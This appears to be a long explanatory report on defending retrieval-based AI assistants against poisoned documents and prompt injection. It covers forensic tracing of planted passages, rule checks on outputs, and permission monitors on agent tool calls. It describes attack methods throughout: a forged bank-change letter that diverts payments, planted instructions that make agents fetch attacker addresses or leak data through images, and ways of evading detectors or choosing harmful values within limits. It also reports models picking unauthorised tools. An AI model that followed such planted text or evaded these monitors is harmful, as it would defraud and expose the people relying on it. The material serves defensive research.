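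The researchers tested RAGForensics on 50 wrong answers for each of three attacks on three question sets, usually with five planted passages per question. It missed 0% to 3.2% of the planted passages and wrongly flagged 0.4% to 2.7% of the harmless ones it examined. The results held with up to 40 planted passages per question. When the researchers added a sentence to each planted passage claiming that the passage would lead to the correct answer, the judge still detected the passages. A simpler method, asking the answering model which passages it had used, missed 17% to 33% of the planted false facts.

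A "yes" means a passage supports the wrong answer, but it does not prove fraud. If Northgate had really changed banks and the assistant used the old account, RAGForensics would flag genuine invoices. The answer might also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the collection. The researchers therefore suggest removing the flagged passages and asking the question again. If the same wrong answer comes back, they conclude that an attack did not cause it.

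### Scoring each document's responsibility

In *Who Taught the Lie?*, the same seven researchers and two others (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested RAGForensics on four attacks that make a system refuse to answer. It missed 54% to 87% of the planted passages on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. After the researchers removed everything it had flagged, the four attacks still succeeded in 55% to 97% of cases across five question sets. They attribute these failures to instructions in the planted passages that mislead the model judging them.

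RAGOrigin first decides how much of the collection to examine. It ranks the passages by similarity to the question and divides them into groups of *K*. The model answers the question from each group in turn, and the search stops once only half of the groups tried so far have produced the wrong answer. With *K* = 5, if the top five passages lead to the wrong answer, 9082, and the next five lead to 4417, the search ends with ten suspects.

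RAGOrigin then makes three measurements for each passage *u*:

- **ES(u)** is the similarity between the embeddings of the passage and the question.
- **SC(u)** is the average log-probability that a small language model gives to the words of the question after reading the passage. It is high when the passage is closely related to the question.
- **GC(u)** is the average log-probability that the same model gives to the reported wrong answer after reading the passage and the question.

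The three are on different scales, so the software converts each to a number of standard deviations above or below the average of all suspects. The responsibility score is the mean of the three converted values:

RS(u) = (ES′(u) + SC′(u) + GC′(u)) / 3.

If the forged letter is 0.6, 0.9 and 1.8 standard deviations above average, its score is the mean of the three, 1.1. An old invoice with values of 0.3, 0 and −0.6 scores −0.1. A clustering algorithm then divides the suspect documents into two groups by score, and RAGOrigin labels the higher-scoring group as planted. Clustering avoids a fixed threshold, which might work for one attack and fail on another.

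Across five question sets and nine attacks, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the harmless suspect passages and missed less than 1% of the planted ones. After the researchers removed the flagged passages, the attacks succeeded in at most 1% of cases. Tracing one wrong answer took about two seconds on a machine with eight data-centre graphics processors and cost at most $0.0004 in fees for a commercial model. The variable search range was essential, because a version that examined only the top five passages missed up to 80% of the planted passages.

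The researchers also tried to evade their own system. They added harmless text to the planted passages, combined passages aimed at different questions, and appended strings optimised to lower the second and third measurements. On Natural Questions, RAGOrigin still missed almost none of the planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 4% of harmless suspects.

These tests covered only wrong answers caused by an attack. The clustering step always produces a higher-scoring group, so RAGOrigin may flag clean passages when the model simply made a mistake. Asking the question again without the flagged passages is therefore a useful safeguard here too. Both systems expect a question and an answer, so to trace a faulty payment call, the company would have to restate it as a question about Northgate's account, with 9082 as the wrong answer.

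Neither system can start until someone knows an answer was wrong. The researchers assume that users will report errors through a feedback button, but a clerk who reads that Northgate has changed banks has no reason to press it. A failed test question provides the same information, the question and the wrong answer, without a user report.

A shift in stance is harder to trace because no single answer has to be clearly wrong. RAGForensics also cannot trace attacks that cause random errors instead of an answer the attacker chose. In these cases, an investigator can use the log to find documents that began appearing in the context around the time the counts changed.

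### Quarantine and past answers

Quarantine removes a suspect document from retrieval without deleting it. The company keeps the original letter and its email headers as evidence, and can restore the document if it proves genuine. It should also search for copies and for other documents from the same sender.

Removing the planted text does not guarantee a correct answer. After Zhang and colleagues deleted the passages that RAGForensics flagged, the attacker's answer disappeared on two question sets and remained in 6% to 12% of cases on HotpotQA. But the system gave the correct answer in only 40% to 84% of cases, depending on the attack and question set. The remaining passages may not contain the answer, in which case the system instructs the model to say that it doesn't know.

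For each question, the researchers added to the collection a short text that gave the correct answer. They enclosed it in special markers and told the model to trust marked text over everything else, which raised accuracy to between 96% and 100%. The high score is unsurprising because someone had to supply the correct answer to each question. An attacker who learns the markers could also use them to make the model trust false text.

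Next, the company uses the log to find every past answer that had the quarantined letter in its context. Suppose there are 60, including 12 proposed payments, 3 of which went through. Staff check those three first, while the money may still be recoverable. They can compare the account numbers in the payments with the vendor master file. For the other answers, software can rerun each question without the letter and flag answers that change in substance. Some will change only because the model's wording varies between runs.

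Earlier answers may also have become sources. If an employee saved a September summary containing the false account number to the shared folder, the retriever could return it in October, even after the letter was quarantined. The search therefore has to include documents the assistant helped write. Keeping the question about Northgate's account in the nightly tests would help reveal any copy the search missed.

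## Rule checks on high-stakes content

The nightly check compares the assistant's replies to test questions with the vendor master file. Software can make the same comparison on a real output before anyone acts on it, and can also apply fixed rules, such as flagging a missing dose or an amount over a limit. These checks are ordinary code, so the same output always gets the same result, and planted text cannot change how the code works. But they can catch only the errors that someone thought to write a rule for.

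### A pharmacy system that stops at a mismatch

*Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes MEDIC, an early system of this kind that ran at Amazon Pharmacy. Technicians there retype each prescriber's directions in standard wording, and a pharmacist checks the result. A small slip can be fatal, such as typing "once daily" instead of "once weekly" for the drug methotrexate. MEDIC suggests the standard wording to the technician.

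MEDIC first uses hundreds of pattern rules to clean up abbreviations and typing errors. A small language model then labels the parts of the direction, such as the verb, dose, route and frequency. In the last stage, ordinary code fills some gaps from a medication catalogue, assembles the direction and applies five stop rules. MEDIC makes no suggestion if:

1. a part disagrees with the catalogue, such as "apply" for a tablet that patients take by mouth;
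2. any part has more than one value;
3. the direction has a dose but no verb, and the drug requires one;
4. the frequency is missing;
5. the drug is a tablet or capsule and the dose is missing.

The catalogue combines two public drug databases with Amazon Pharmacy's own records, which pharmacists and certified technicians maintain. The public data updates daily and covers about 99% of the pharmacy's medications.

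The rules stopped MEDIC from making a suggestion in about 20% of cases, a figure that Pais and colleagues rounded to the nearest multiple of 20% for confidentiality. Across 1,200 prescriptions, suggestions from a rival model trained on 1.5 million past directions would have caused about 1.5 times as many near misses (errors that a pharmacist catches before they reach the patient) as MEDIC's. But on the prescriptions where MEDIC did make a suggestion, the rival would have caused only 0.58 times as many. The rival did worse overall because it still produced confident directions for the difficult cases where the rules stopped MEDIC.

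Amazon then replaced its existing production system with MEDIC for a trial period, and near misses involving directions fell by 33%. Other changes may have contributed, since this was a before-and-after comparison. The figure also compares the whole of MEDIC with an older system that already had some rules, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the five stop rules. Even so, results from live use are rare. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026) reviewed 83 studies and found that most used past data, benchmarks or small proofs of concept.

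MEDIC also compares what the technician types with what the prescriber wrote. It flagged 95.1% of 795 past errors but did less well on wrong verbs and dose forms, mainly because the catalogue was incomplete. All 795 cases contained an error, so the test could not measure the false-positive rate.

In their July 2025 conference talk *Gen AI Applications in Amazon Pharmacy*, Chen and Pais still presented MEDIC with the 33% figure and named no successor. AWS's undated blog post *Pharmacy in the Cloud* describes software that extracts text from faxed prescriptions and matches it to the pharmacy's drug catalogue, but does not mention MEDIC or give error rates.

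### What a rule can test

A payment assistant could use several kinds of rule, each of which misses some errors.

| Rule | Example for a payment | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | Supplier, account, amount and currency are present | A wrong account number |
| Units and limits | The amount is in pounds and below £50,000 | £19,400 instead of £18,400 |
| Relations between values | The invoice lines add up to the total | An invoice that is false throughout |
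| Trusted catalogue | The account matches the vendor master file | A wrong entry in the file |
| Consistency | The account stays the same when the clerk rewords the request | A false account that appears in every answer |

A schema specifies the required fields and their data types. Current models rarely violate one, but fitting the schema is weak evidence that the values are right. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting structured records from articles, scanned documents and meeting transcripts. GPT-5.4's output fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were exactly right. The scoring was strict, counting "United States" as wrong where the answer was "American", and the researchers work for a company whose own model was in the comparison. Still, a schema check cannot catch a wrong account number that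 is in the right format.

Limits work only if the code converts units first. If the maximum dose is 20 mg, then 500 micrograms is acceptable and 0.5 g is 25 times the limit. Code that compares only the numbers would reject the 500 micrograms and accept the 0.5 g.

Rules about how pieces of content relate to each other can catch errors that look normal in isolation. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026), which covers clinical trial reports, includes the rule that a subgroup cannot have a higher count than the group it belongs to. In *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation* (2025), a language model edits programs for industrial robots, and a validator checks that the model made the intended changes and no others.

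A rule can also apply only under certain conditions. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, describe a system for writing damage reports on medical devices. If the input contains a safety-critical term, it must also contain a failure mode and a risk category. In logical notation, the rule is

¬K ∨ (F ∧ R),

where K means that such a term is present, F that the failure mode is present, and R that the risk category is present. The system runs checks like this before the model writes anything. Afterwards, it compares dates, identifiers and numbers in the report with the source text, treating 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024 as the same date. It detected over 83% of invented items of this kind.

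Like a grounding check, this comparison accepts a false number if the source contains it. The pharmacovigilance guardrail in *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (2024) has the same limitation because it checks whether an English report names the same drugs and adverse events as the Japanese original.

Rule checks also depend on having complete and correct rules. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) describes a catalogue of 147 rules for railway data, which its developers built with help from a language model. They warn that an error goes undetected if its rule is missing or wrong, and they have people review the rules. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* also limits the language model's role, letting it suggest possible problems in a trial report but leaving fixed code or a person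 to decide whether the report is wrong.

### From a failed rule to a decision

When an output breaks a rule, the software can block it, pass it to a person, or ask the model to fix it. In the Duke University preprint *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026) tested all three on medical answers. Each answer comes with a safety card, a structured form on which the model records the type of answer, its confidence, any missing information and the tools it used. The software checks the answer and the card against five groups of rules, called gates.

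| Gate | What it tests | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | The card is valid and has all seven required fields | The confidence field is missing |
| Authority | The answer stays within the assistant's role | An answer labelled as general education gives a specific dose |
| Completeness | The answer takes account of missing, contradictory or outdated information | The model recommends treatment although its card lists missing information |
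| Tool | Tool calls concern the right patient, and treatment advice has a tool-verified source | The model looks up another patient's record |
| Metamorphic | Answers to altered versions of a case are consistent | The advice becomes more specific after information is removed |

The last gate needs two versions of the same case, so it is easier to use in testing than on live requests. The gates contain 14 rules, and a fifteenth rule limits the number of repairs. None of these rules checks a dose against a numeric range or a drug against a catalogue.

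The full procedure has five steps:

1. The model writes the answer and the card.
2. The code applies every rule and releases the answer if it passes.
3. If the answer breaks a repairable rule, the code sends the model repair instructions for the rules it broke.
4. The code checks the new version, and allows at most two repairs.
5. If the answer still fails, the code escalates the case to a clinician.

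A tool call for the wrong patient skips the repair steps. The code blocks it at once, because the harm could be irreversible.

Wu and colleagues ran these checks with and without handoff. With handoff, a fixed message such as "Please consult your healthcare provider" replaces any blocked or escalated answer. Without handoff, the user receives the answer even though it failed the checks.

### How much the gates withheld

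The study tested five models on two sets of 200 scenarios. One set is synthetic and covers eight types of harm equally, and the other comes from hospital records. The table shows results for the study's recommended configuration, which adds prompts that help the model repair badly formatted output. Each cell gives the result for the synthetic set first and the hospital set second.

| Model | Broke a rule with no checks | Broke a rule with handoff | Withheld with handoff | Broke a rule without handoff |
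|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.0% / 69.5% | 2.5% / 2.0% | 48.5% / 44.0% | 49.5% / 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% / 72.5% | 1.0% / 1.0% | 35.0% / 35.0% | 35.0% / 36.0% |
| Meditron 7B | 24.0% / 19.5% | 3.5% / 0.0% | 19.0% / 15.5% | 20.5% / 15.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% / 16.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 1.5% / 5.0% | 0.5% / 3.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.5% / 14.0% | 1.0% / 0.0% | 0.5% / 0.5% | 1.0% / 0.5% |

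Wu and colleagues report a violation rate of at most 6% with handoff, and the highest rate in their main tables is 4.0%. Without handoff, they report 0% to 50% depending on the model, but this range uses each model's best configuration. Qwen's rate reaches 82% when the code detects violations without attempting repairs. This is odd because the checks should not change what the user sees without handoff or repairs, and Qwen broke a rule in only 65% of the same scenarios with no checks.

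The low violation rates with handoff are less impressive than they look, because the same rules decide which answers to withhold and which count as violations. The share withheld is more informative. A clinic using Qwen would have to handle nearly half the requests some other way, compared with about 1 in 200 for a clinic using Gemma.

Much of this difference depends on whether the model can repair its own output. In tests without the extra formatting prompts, Qwen succeeded in fewer than 10% of repair attempts, often because its safety card was too badly formed to work with. Sonnet succeeded in 82% to 96% of attempts. Llama 8B was also good at repairs, but about a third of its answers contained tool calls for the wrong patient, which the code blocks without attempting a repair. The formatting prompts more than doubled the share of Qwen's answers that the code released on the synthetic set,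 but they increased the share withheld for Meditron from 11.5% to 19.0%, so developers should test the prompts on the model they plan to use.

A larger test ran Llama 3.1 70B on 2,935 scenarios from 645 patient encounters at three hospital sites. With no checks, 24.9% of its answers broke a rule. Repairs lowered the rate to 0.0% with handoff and 2.4% without it, and the gates withheld only 2.0% of answers. The 8B version of Llama also reached 0.0% with handoff, but only by withholding about 64% of its answers.

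### Answers that pass the rules and are still wrong

Wu and colleagues asked an emergency physician to review 50 outputs from the 70B test to check whether answers that follow the rules are also medically sound. The physician did not know which outputs the gates had allowed. Of the 30 allowed answers, the physician judged 5 potentially harmful, including 2 of catastrophic severity. The errors included a misread laboratory result, a missed acute neurological problem and an unsuitable drug. All five were errors of clinical reasoning, which the rules do not test.

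With only 30 answers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 34%. One physician's judgement is also limited evidence, but it is enough to show that answers can be harmful even when the violation rate is 0.0%.

The gates had blocked or escalated the other 20 outputs, so the physician saw only the message telling the user to consult a healthcare provider. The physician rated none of these outputs harmful but found critical information missing from all of them. The review therefore cannot show how many of the withheld answers were safe.

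Results on HealthBench Hard, a separate benchmark of 1,000 difficult medical conversations, show the same gap between following rules and giving good answers. GPT-4.1 graded the answers using different criteria. With repairs and handoff, Llama 8B again had a violation rate of 0.0%, but the gates released only 9.8% of its answers. Fine-tuning on examples of correct safety cards raised that share to 64.3%. Answer quality scores still stayed between 0.02 and 0.07 across the configurations tested, which the researchers attribute to the small model.

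### If someone had altered the documents

Wu and colleagues did not manipulate any retrieved documents. One of their eight types of harm involves embedded instructions that conflict with the clinician's, but they did not test documents containing false facts, so the effect of a false fact has to be inferred from the rules.

Several rules rely on what the model writes on its safety card. For example, the code stops a treatment recommendation if the card lists missing information, and it requires escalation for certain answers if the card reports low confidence. A planted guideline that plainly states a false dose could lead the model to report high confidence and nothing missing. If retrieval counts as a tool, the same guideline might also satisfy the rule that treatment advice needs a tool-verified source. The code would be harder to mislead if it read the patient's record directly instead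 of relying on the model's description.

A numeric range would stop some false values. Suppose the hospital adds a rule that a single dose *d* of some drug must satisfy

5 mg ≤ d ≤ 20 mg,

and the right dose for a particular patient is 5 mg. A planted guideline that recommends 200 mg produces an answer that fails. One that recommends 20 mg produces an answer that passes, although the dose is four times too high. An attacker who knows the range can choose the most harmful value inside it.

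A narrower range limits how far an attacker can change a dose without triggering the rule. The hospital could calculate the limits from the patient's weight and kidney function, but it would need trustworthy data on both, and the rule would block more doses that a doctor had good reason to prescribe. Limits also need to be specific. A minimum dose for treating syphilis would catch the penicillin underdose in Ren's test of a medical assistant, but a broad range covering every use of the drug might not.

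For payments, the company can compare the invoice with its own purchase order. If Northgate's order is for £18,400 and the rule allows a difference of 2%, the amount must be between £18,032 and £18,768. Someone who alters the invoice can then gain at most £368. The code has to compare account numbers exactly with a trusted record, because a number close to the right one is still wrong.

### Document A and the vendor master file

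Suppose the assistant has read Document A, the forged letter, and proposes to pay Northgate's September invoice into the account ending in 9082. Before releasing the payment, ordinary code looks up Northgate in the vendor master file. The file lists the account ending in 4417, so the code rejects the payment.

The check would also stop Document B. It only compares the account number with the file, so it works the same way whether the model relied on a false statement or followed a planted instruction. Grounding checks and instruction detectors, by contrast, do worse against Document A than against Document B.

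The code has to read the file directly, without asking a language model that has the letter in its context. It should also take the supplier's identity from the clerk's request. Otherwise, an attacker with an approved account under a similar name could get the assistant to propose that supplier, and the account would match the file. Wu and colleagues' rule on patient identity similarly compares the identifier in a tool call with the one for the current session.

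After a mismatch, it is better to hold the payment, as the clinical system does with a wrong-patient call, and phone Northgate on a number the company already had. The code could instead make the assistant use the account on file, which would send the money to the genuine account ending in 4417. But the forged letter would stay in the mailbox, and staff might never learn of the attempted fraud. If Northgate really had changed banks, the payment would go to an old account.

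The check will also flag payments when a supplier really has changed banks, about once a week at the rate in the earlier example, and staff have to confirm each change. The code should also hold payments to new suppliers, because they have no entry in the file.

The check works only if an attacker cannot change the vendor master file. A letter about a new bank account is, in effect, a request to change the supplier's record. If a clerk, or an assistant with permission to edit the file, copies 9082 into it, the check will approve every later payment to the criminal and reject payments to the genuine account. MEDIC's catalogue is similarly exposed, because staff update it after reviewing suggestions that technicians rejected or heavily edited. Quality specialists help with that review, whereas a supplier file that anyone in the finance team can edit may have no such safeguard.

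## Permission checks on actions

The comparison with the vendor master file protects the payment function, but an assistant may also be able to call other functions, such as one that edits that file. If it can send email, a planted instruction could make it forward the supplier list to a stranger. A reference monitor covers all these functions because it is ordinary code outside the model that must authorise every proposed action before the action runs.

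*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) traces reference monitors to a 1972 study for the US Air Force and applies them to agents by assuming that the model may propose any action. An assistant that follows a planted instruction still has the user's permissions but uses them for someone else, so the monitor limits those permissions to what the user's request needs.

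### From a proposed call to a decision

Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to pay the September invoice from Northgate Timber. A monitor handles the request in six steps:

1. Before the assistant reads any documents, software records what the request authorises. Here that is searching the mailbox and making one payment to Northgate for the September invoice. Sending email and editing supplier records are not on the list.
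2. The model reads the retrieved documents and proposes a call, such as a payment of £18,400 to the account ending in 9082.
3. The code normalises the arguments, which means putting them in one standard form. It removes spaces from account numbers and converts amounts to pence, so that two spellings of one value cannot get different decisions.
4. It compares the function and each argument with the record from step 1.
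5. It applies data-flow rules, which limit where information from a given source may go.
6. It executes the call and counts the payment as used, or it denies the call and tells the model why.

The count in step 6 prevents a second payment. In *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), a policy language with its own monitor, the code deducts each attempt from the allowance before the tool runs and doesn't restore it if the tool fails. This makes sense for payments because an error message can arrive after the money has been sent.

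The number of harmful calls that get through depends heavily on how strictly the code carries out step 4. Aljumaily and colleagues wrote four monitors and ran 33 harmful variants of tool calls through each, without a model. A tool allow-list, which checks only the function's name, admitted 27. Simple checks on the arguments admitted 18, and more careful ones admitted 6. The strictest monitor, which ties each permission to the values the task needs and adds a rule on confidential data, admitted one. With only an allow-list, the payment assistant could pay anyone, because the request does call for the payment function.

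### Taint tracking

The data-flow rules in step 5 depend on where information came from. Taint tracking records which data or sessions untrusted text has influenced. The coarse version flags whole sessions. Once the assistant has read an email from outside the company, the monitor applies stricter rules to everything the assistant does until the session ends. This is easy to build, but an accounts-payable assistant reads outside documents in nearly every session, so the flag would almost always be on.

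A finer version attaches a label to each piece of data. In Agenra, a label (*s*, *C*, *t*) holds a sensitivity level *s*, a set of categories *C*, and a flag *t* for whether the source is trusted. When an operation uses two pieces of data, the result gets the combined label

(s₁, C₁, t₁) ⊔ (s₂, C₂, t₂) = (max(s₁, s₂), C₁ ∪ C₂, t₁ ∧ t₂).

When two inputs are combined, the result takes the higher sensitivity and the categories of both, and it is trusted only if both inputs are. For example, the assistant might write a note from Northgate's entry in the vendor master file, labelled (Confidential, {bank details}, trusted), and the forged letter, labelled (Internal, {correspondence}, untrusted). The note's label is then (Confidential, {bank details, correspondence}, untrusted). One rule can keep the note from leaving the company, and another can stop the assistant from using values in the note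 to choose where to send money.

It is hard to tell which data a language model used, because anything in its context may have influenced the text it writes. Agenra addresses this by having the model refer to stored values by identifier. When the code checks a call, it looks up each value and its label, so the model cannot submit a private report under the label of a public summary.

CaMeL, a system from 2025, has the model write a program, and an interpreter tracks the origin of every value while the program runs. Aljumaily and colleagues cite published results in which CaMeL solves 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

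The drawbacks are much greater with small models. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL on 15 open models, most with 12 billion parameters or fewer. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded. But without attacks, CaMeL completed only 24.9% of the tasks, compared with 59.4% for the undefended agents. It also used more than three times as many tokens as they did in tests with and without attacks. One model failed to produce a program that would run in 68% of episodes.

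A trusted label shows where content came from, not whether it is true. If an employee types 9082 from the forged letter into an internal spreadsheet, the number may have a trusted label when the application later retrieves it. A gap in the record of where data came from has the same effect, so every tool that copies or transforms data has to report what data it used.

### Outgoing messages, links and images

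An agent can leak data when it has access to private records, reads text from outsiders and can communicate with the outside world. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau et al., 2026) notes that this can happen even while the agent does its assigned job, and argues that a policy should remove or restrict at least one of these three capabilities.

A simple rule for email is to block all outgoing messages after the assistant has read confidential data. A company that needs such emails can write a narrower rule. One of Agenra's examples lets an assistant send a colleague a summary of a private report. Only data labeled Public may reach the mail function, and data can get that label only through a function that copies approved fields out of the report. The protection depends on that function selecting the right fields, because changing the label on data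 does not remove any secrets it contains.

Opening a web page can leak data, even though it seems like reading, because the request goes to someone else's server and the address can contain data. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) sorted AgentDojo's 69 tools by hand into 44 that only read the user's own data, 24 that write or send something, and one that fetches web pages. Exempting the 44 local tools from checks did not let any more attacks do damage, but exempting the web tool did. Xu, Liu and Nakayama's defence, CapLite, opens only addresses that the user's request contains. When planted text told agents to fetch an attacker's address, undefended agents did so in 85 of 168 tests, while agents with CapLite did so in none.

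An image in an answer can send data out in the same way, because the chat window may fetch it from a web address as soon as the answer appears. A monitor on tool calls cannot catch this, because no tool is called. The software that displays the answer therefore needs its own rule, such as loading images only from the company's servers. The payment assistant could do without remote images.

Another approach is to keep secrets out of the model's context. The system of Millstone and colleagues also filters what a tool returns before the model reads it. Their employer, Redpanda Data, uses a fuller version in production. In the main comparison, which used imitations of two business systems, the share of trials with a leak or a forbidden change fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share of tasks that the agents fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, but the share they completed both usefully and safely rose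 by about 22 percentage points. Four answers still contained an exact protected value that had never entered the context, because the model had worked it out from other data. In another trial, the number of rows left after filtering revealed protected information.

### Rules that people write

Step 1, turning the clerk's request into a list of permitted calls, is the hardest part of building a monitor. The simplest way is to have someone who knows the application write the list. In Agenra, a developer declares the tools, the labels of the data sources, the permitted recipients and the number of times each action may occur. Each action must be permitted in two lists, one for the user and one for the application. A compiled program checks every call, and properties of its functions have been proved with Lean, software that verifies mathematical proofs.

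Hand-written rules go wrong most easily when someone changes them. Suppose a task involves one payment each to suppliers A and B. The first permission allows one payment to B, and the second allows one to A. A developer then widens the first permission to cover either supplier. If the assistant pays A first, the monitor uses up the first permission because it matches, then blocks the legitimate payment to B. The remaining permission would also let the assistant wrongly pay A a second time.

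Shivakumar and colleagues built a checker for such changes and tested it on 51 revisions they wrote. It approved all 21 that kept every legitimate sequence of actions working and none of the 30 that broke one. An approved change can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on sending a report from one to two keeps every old sequence working but also permits a second send.

The approach relies on the developer to describe the tools correctly and to think of every requirement. An early version of the report policy checked that the outgoing text was public but not that it came from the report, so the monitor would have let the assistant send unrelated public text to the right colleague.

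### Rules generated before the documents arrive

A general-purpose assistant receives too many different requests for someone to write rules for each one. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system from Google, has a language model write the rules. This model receives the user's request and the tool documentation but no retrieved text, so instructions planted in retrieved text cannot reach it before it sets the rules.

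A Sapien policy is a pattern of permitted calls with conditions on their arguments. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy requires the agent to read the list of invoices first. It then permits one payment, to Acme, for an amount that appears in that list. Ordinary code checks each call, and if a call is denied, the agent receives an explanation so that it can try again.

To test Sapien's policies, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and looked for any sequence of permitted calls that would reach the attacker's goal. With four current models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, the policies ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo. A tool allow-list generated for each task ruled out 83% to 87%. The gap was wider on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, where the attackers' goals mostly needed tools that the task also used.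 With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the policies ruled out 65% of 212 attacks on Toolathlon, and the allow-list ruled out 32%.

With the policies in place, agents completed only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. Writing a policy took 43 to 100 seconds on average, depending on the model. That is a long wait for a clerk with one invoice, but the company could reuse a policy for requests of the same kind.

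Shavit's system also has a model write a plan from the request and the tool list. In replays of logged runs from an older GPT-4o agent, the plan's rules would have cut attack success from 45.7% to 3.3%, but they flagged at least one call in 40% of ordinary tasks. The tool allow-list provided most of the protection, and rules about the order of calls caused the most false alarms. Removing the ordering rules and exempting local reads lowered the share of ordinary tasks flagged to 27.6%, with attack success at 4.3%. In a live pilot with a current agent, no attacks succeeded even without the monitor, so tests with standard attacks may no longer show how much a monitor adds. Tiffany and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the agent has been hijacked.

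Sapien depends on the request coming from the user and on the model translating it correctly into a policy. A vague request produces a loose policy. Some requests, such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", depend on a document for their details. In that case, Sapien writes the remaining rules from the list after the agent fetches it, so anyone who can edit the list can add permissions without fooling the agent.

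### Rules derived from tool descriptions

CapLite does without a model-written policy. Fixed code reads the description of each tool and classifies it by its verbs, so that "get" and "search" indicate reading while "send" and "pay" indicate writing. In a writing tool, every argument counts as an authority argument unless it is free text, a date or a choice from a fixed list. Authority arguments include recipients, accounts and amounts. The code admits a write only if

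v ∈ G(q) for every authority argument v,

where G(q) is the set of values that the user's request *q* states. It also rejects any write that the model did not plan before reading the first document. If a value appears only in a document, CapLite asks the user to confirm it.

None of the 13,935 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against CapLite across the same 15 open models. With no attack present, agents using CapLite completed 28.1% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for undefended agents. The researchers attribute most of this drop to poor planning by small models. Requests for confirmation, which nobody answered in the tests, account for only 8% to 12% of the failures. The size of the drop with a stronger model is unknown, but a task that depends on values in documents would still need a person.

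In two further tests, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded when the researchers removed the final check on the arguments, and 53 succeeded when they let the model add writes after reading documents.

Xu, Liu and Nakayama also tested Progent, in which the agent's own model writes the policy and updates it after each call. Progent let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models. This is consistent with the results for Sapien, which used much stronger models and kept retrieved text away from the policy writer unless the user had delegated the task to a document. A company that runs a small model on its own computers has more reason to prefer fixed rules.

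### Rules based on identity

Most companies already have rules about which employees may use which systems. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) applies such rules to agents. It places a proxy between the agent and its tools, which are connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to software. Each tool has a tag such as "payments" or "analytics", and each agent presents a signed token with its role. The proxy hides tools outside the agent's role from the model, then checks the role again when the model makes a call.

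Uppala gave three models 200 tasks designed to draw them towards unauthorised tools. With every tool visible, the models chose an unauthorised one in 48.5% to 68.5% of tasks. With a list of permitted tools in the prompt, they still did so in 4% to 37%. With the proxy, the rate was necessarily zero, because the model never received the unauthorised tools and the second check would have stopped any call to them.

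The rates without the proxy are probably higher than they would be in normal use, because the models had to pick a tool every time. In a separate test that let them decline, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool for 99% of requests that its permitted tools could not fulfil. But the two smaller models called no tool for only 13% and 35% of such requests, even with the permitted tools listed in the prompt.

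The proxy added about 1.5 milliseconds to a typical request for the tool list and did not block any authorised calls the models attempted. Success on ordinary requests rose from 73.6% to 82.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and fell from 59.3% to 48.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Uppala attributes the differences to the change in visible tools. The method relies on a trusted token issuer and an accurate list of tools.

Identity rules are good at keeping a travel assistant away from the payment function, but they don't stop a payment assistant from paying the wrong account, because they authorise the tool and not its arguments. They work best as an outer limit, which is how Millstone and colleagues use them. The data owner sets the maximum permissions, and each agent's rules can only narrow them.

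### Two real models behind the monitors

Aljumaily and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of monitors with other defences. They built an environment with 13 tasks and 12 tools and ran two small open models in it, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and with 7 billion parameters. They tested each defence on 156 attack episodes and 78 ordinary episodes per model. The tools were harmless imitations, but the models actually read the planted instructions and proposed tool calls.

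The last column of the table shows benign completion, the share of attack-free tasks that the system completes with its checks switched on. Each cell lists the smaller model's result first.

| Defence | Model proposed the attacker's call | Attack succeeded | Benign completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% / 86% | 66% / 86% | 50% / 99% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% / 55% | 65% / 55% | 59% / 100% |
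| Marked text and a detector | 12% / 0% | 10% / 0% | 37% / 100% |
| Tool allow-list | 63% / 88% | 42% / 67% | 78% / 99% |
| Careful argument checks | 67% / 81% | 9% / 22% | 68% / 95% |
| Strictest monitor | 64% / 84% | 1.3% / 7.7% | 71% / 99% |
| Strictest monitor, marked text and a detector | 12% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 44% / 100% |

With the strictest monitor in place, the models proposed the attacker's call about as often as they did with no defence, but few of those calls took effect. Without a monitor, the smaller model also made unauthorised calls in 40% of ordinary episodes, even when no attacker prompted them. Blocking these calls raised its completion of benign tasks from 50% to 71%.

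The third defence marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, and has the same model check that text for instructions. It did better than the strictest monitor on the larger model, where none of the 156 attacks succeeded and completion of benign tasks did not fall. On the smaller model, it let through 10% of attacks and lowered completion of benign tasks to 37%.

These attacks were fixed texts that nobody adapted to the detector. An attacker who did so might succeed more often, but rewording the text would not change what the monitor permits. The researchers also estimated the effect of ten independent attempts with their best fixed attack. Against the smaller model, success rises to 38% with the detector and 8% with the monitor. Against the larger model, it stays at 0% and 8%, respectively.

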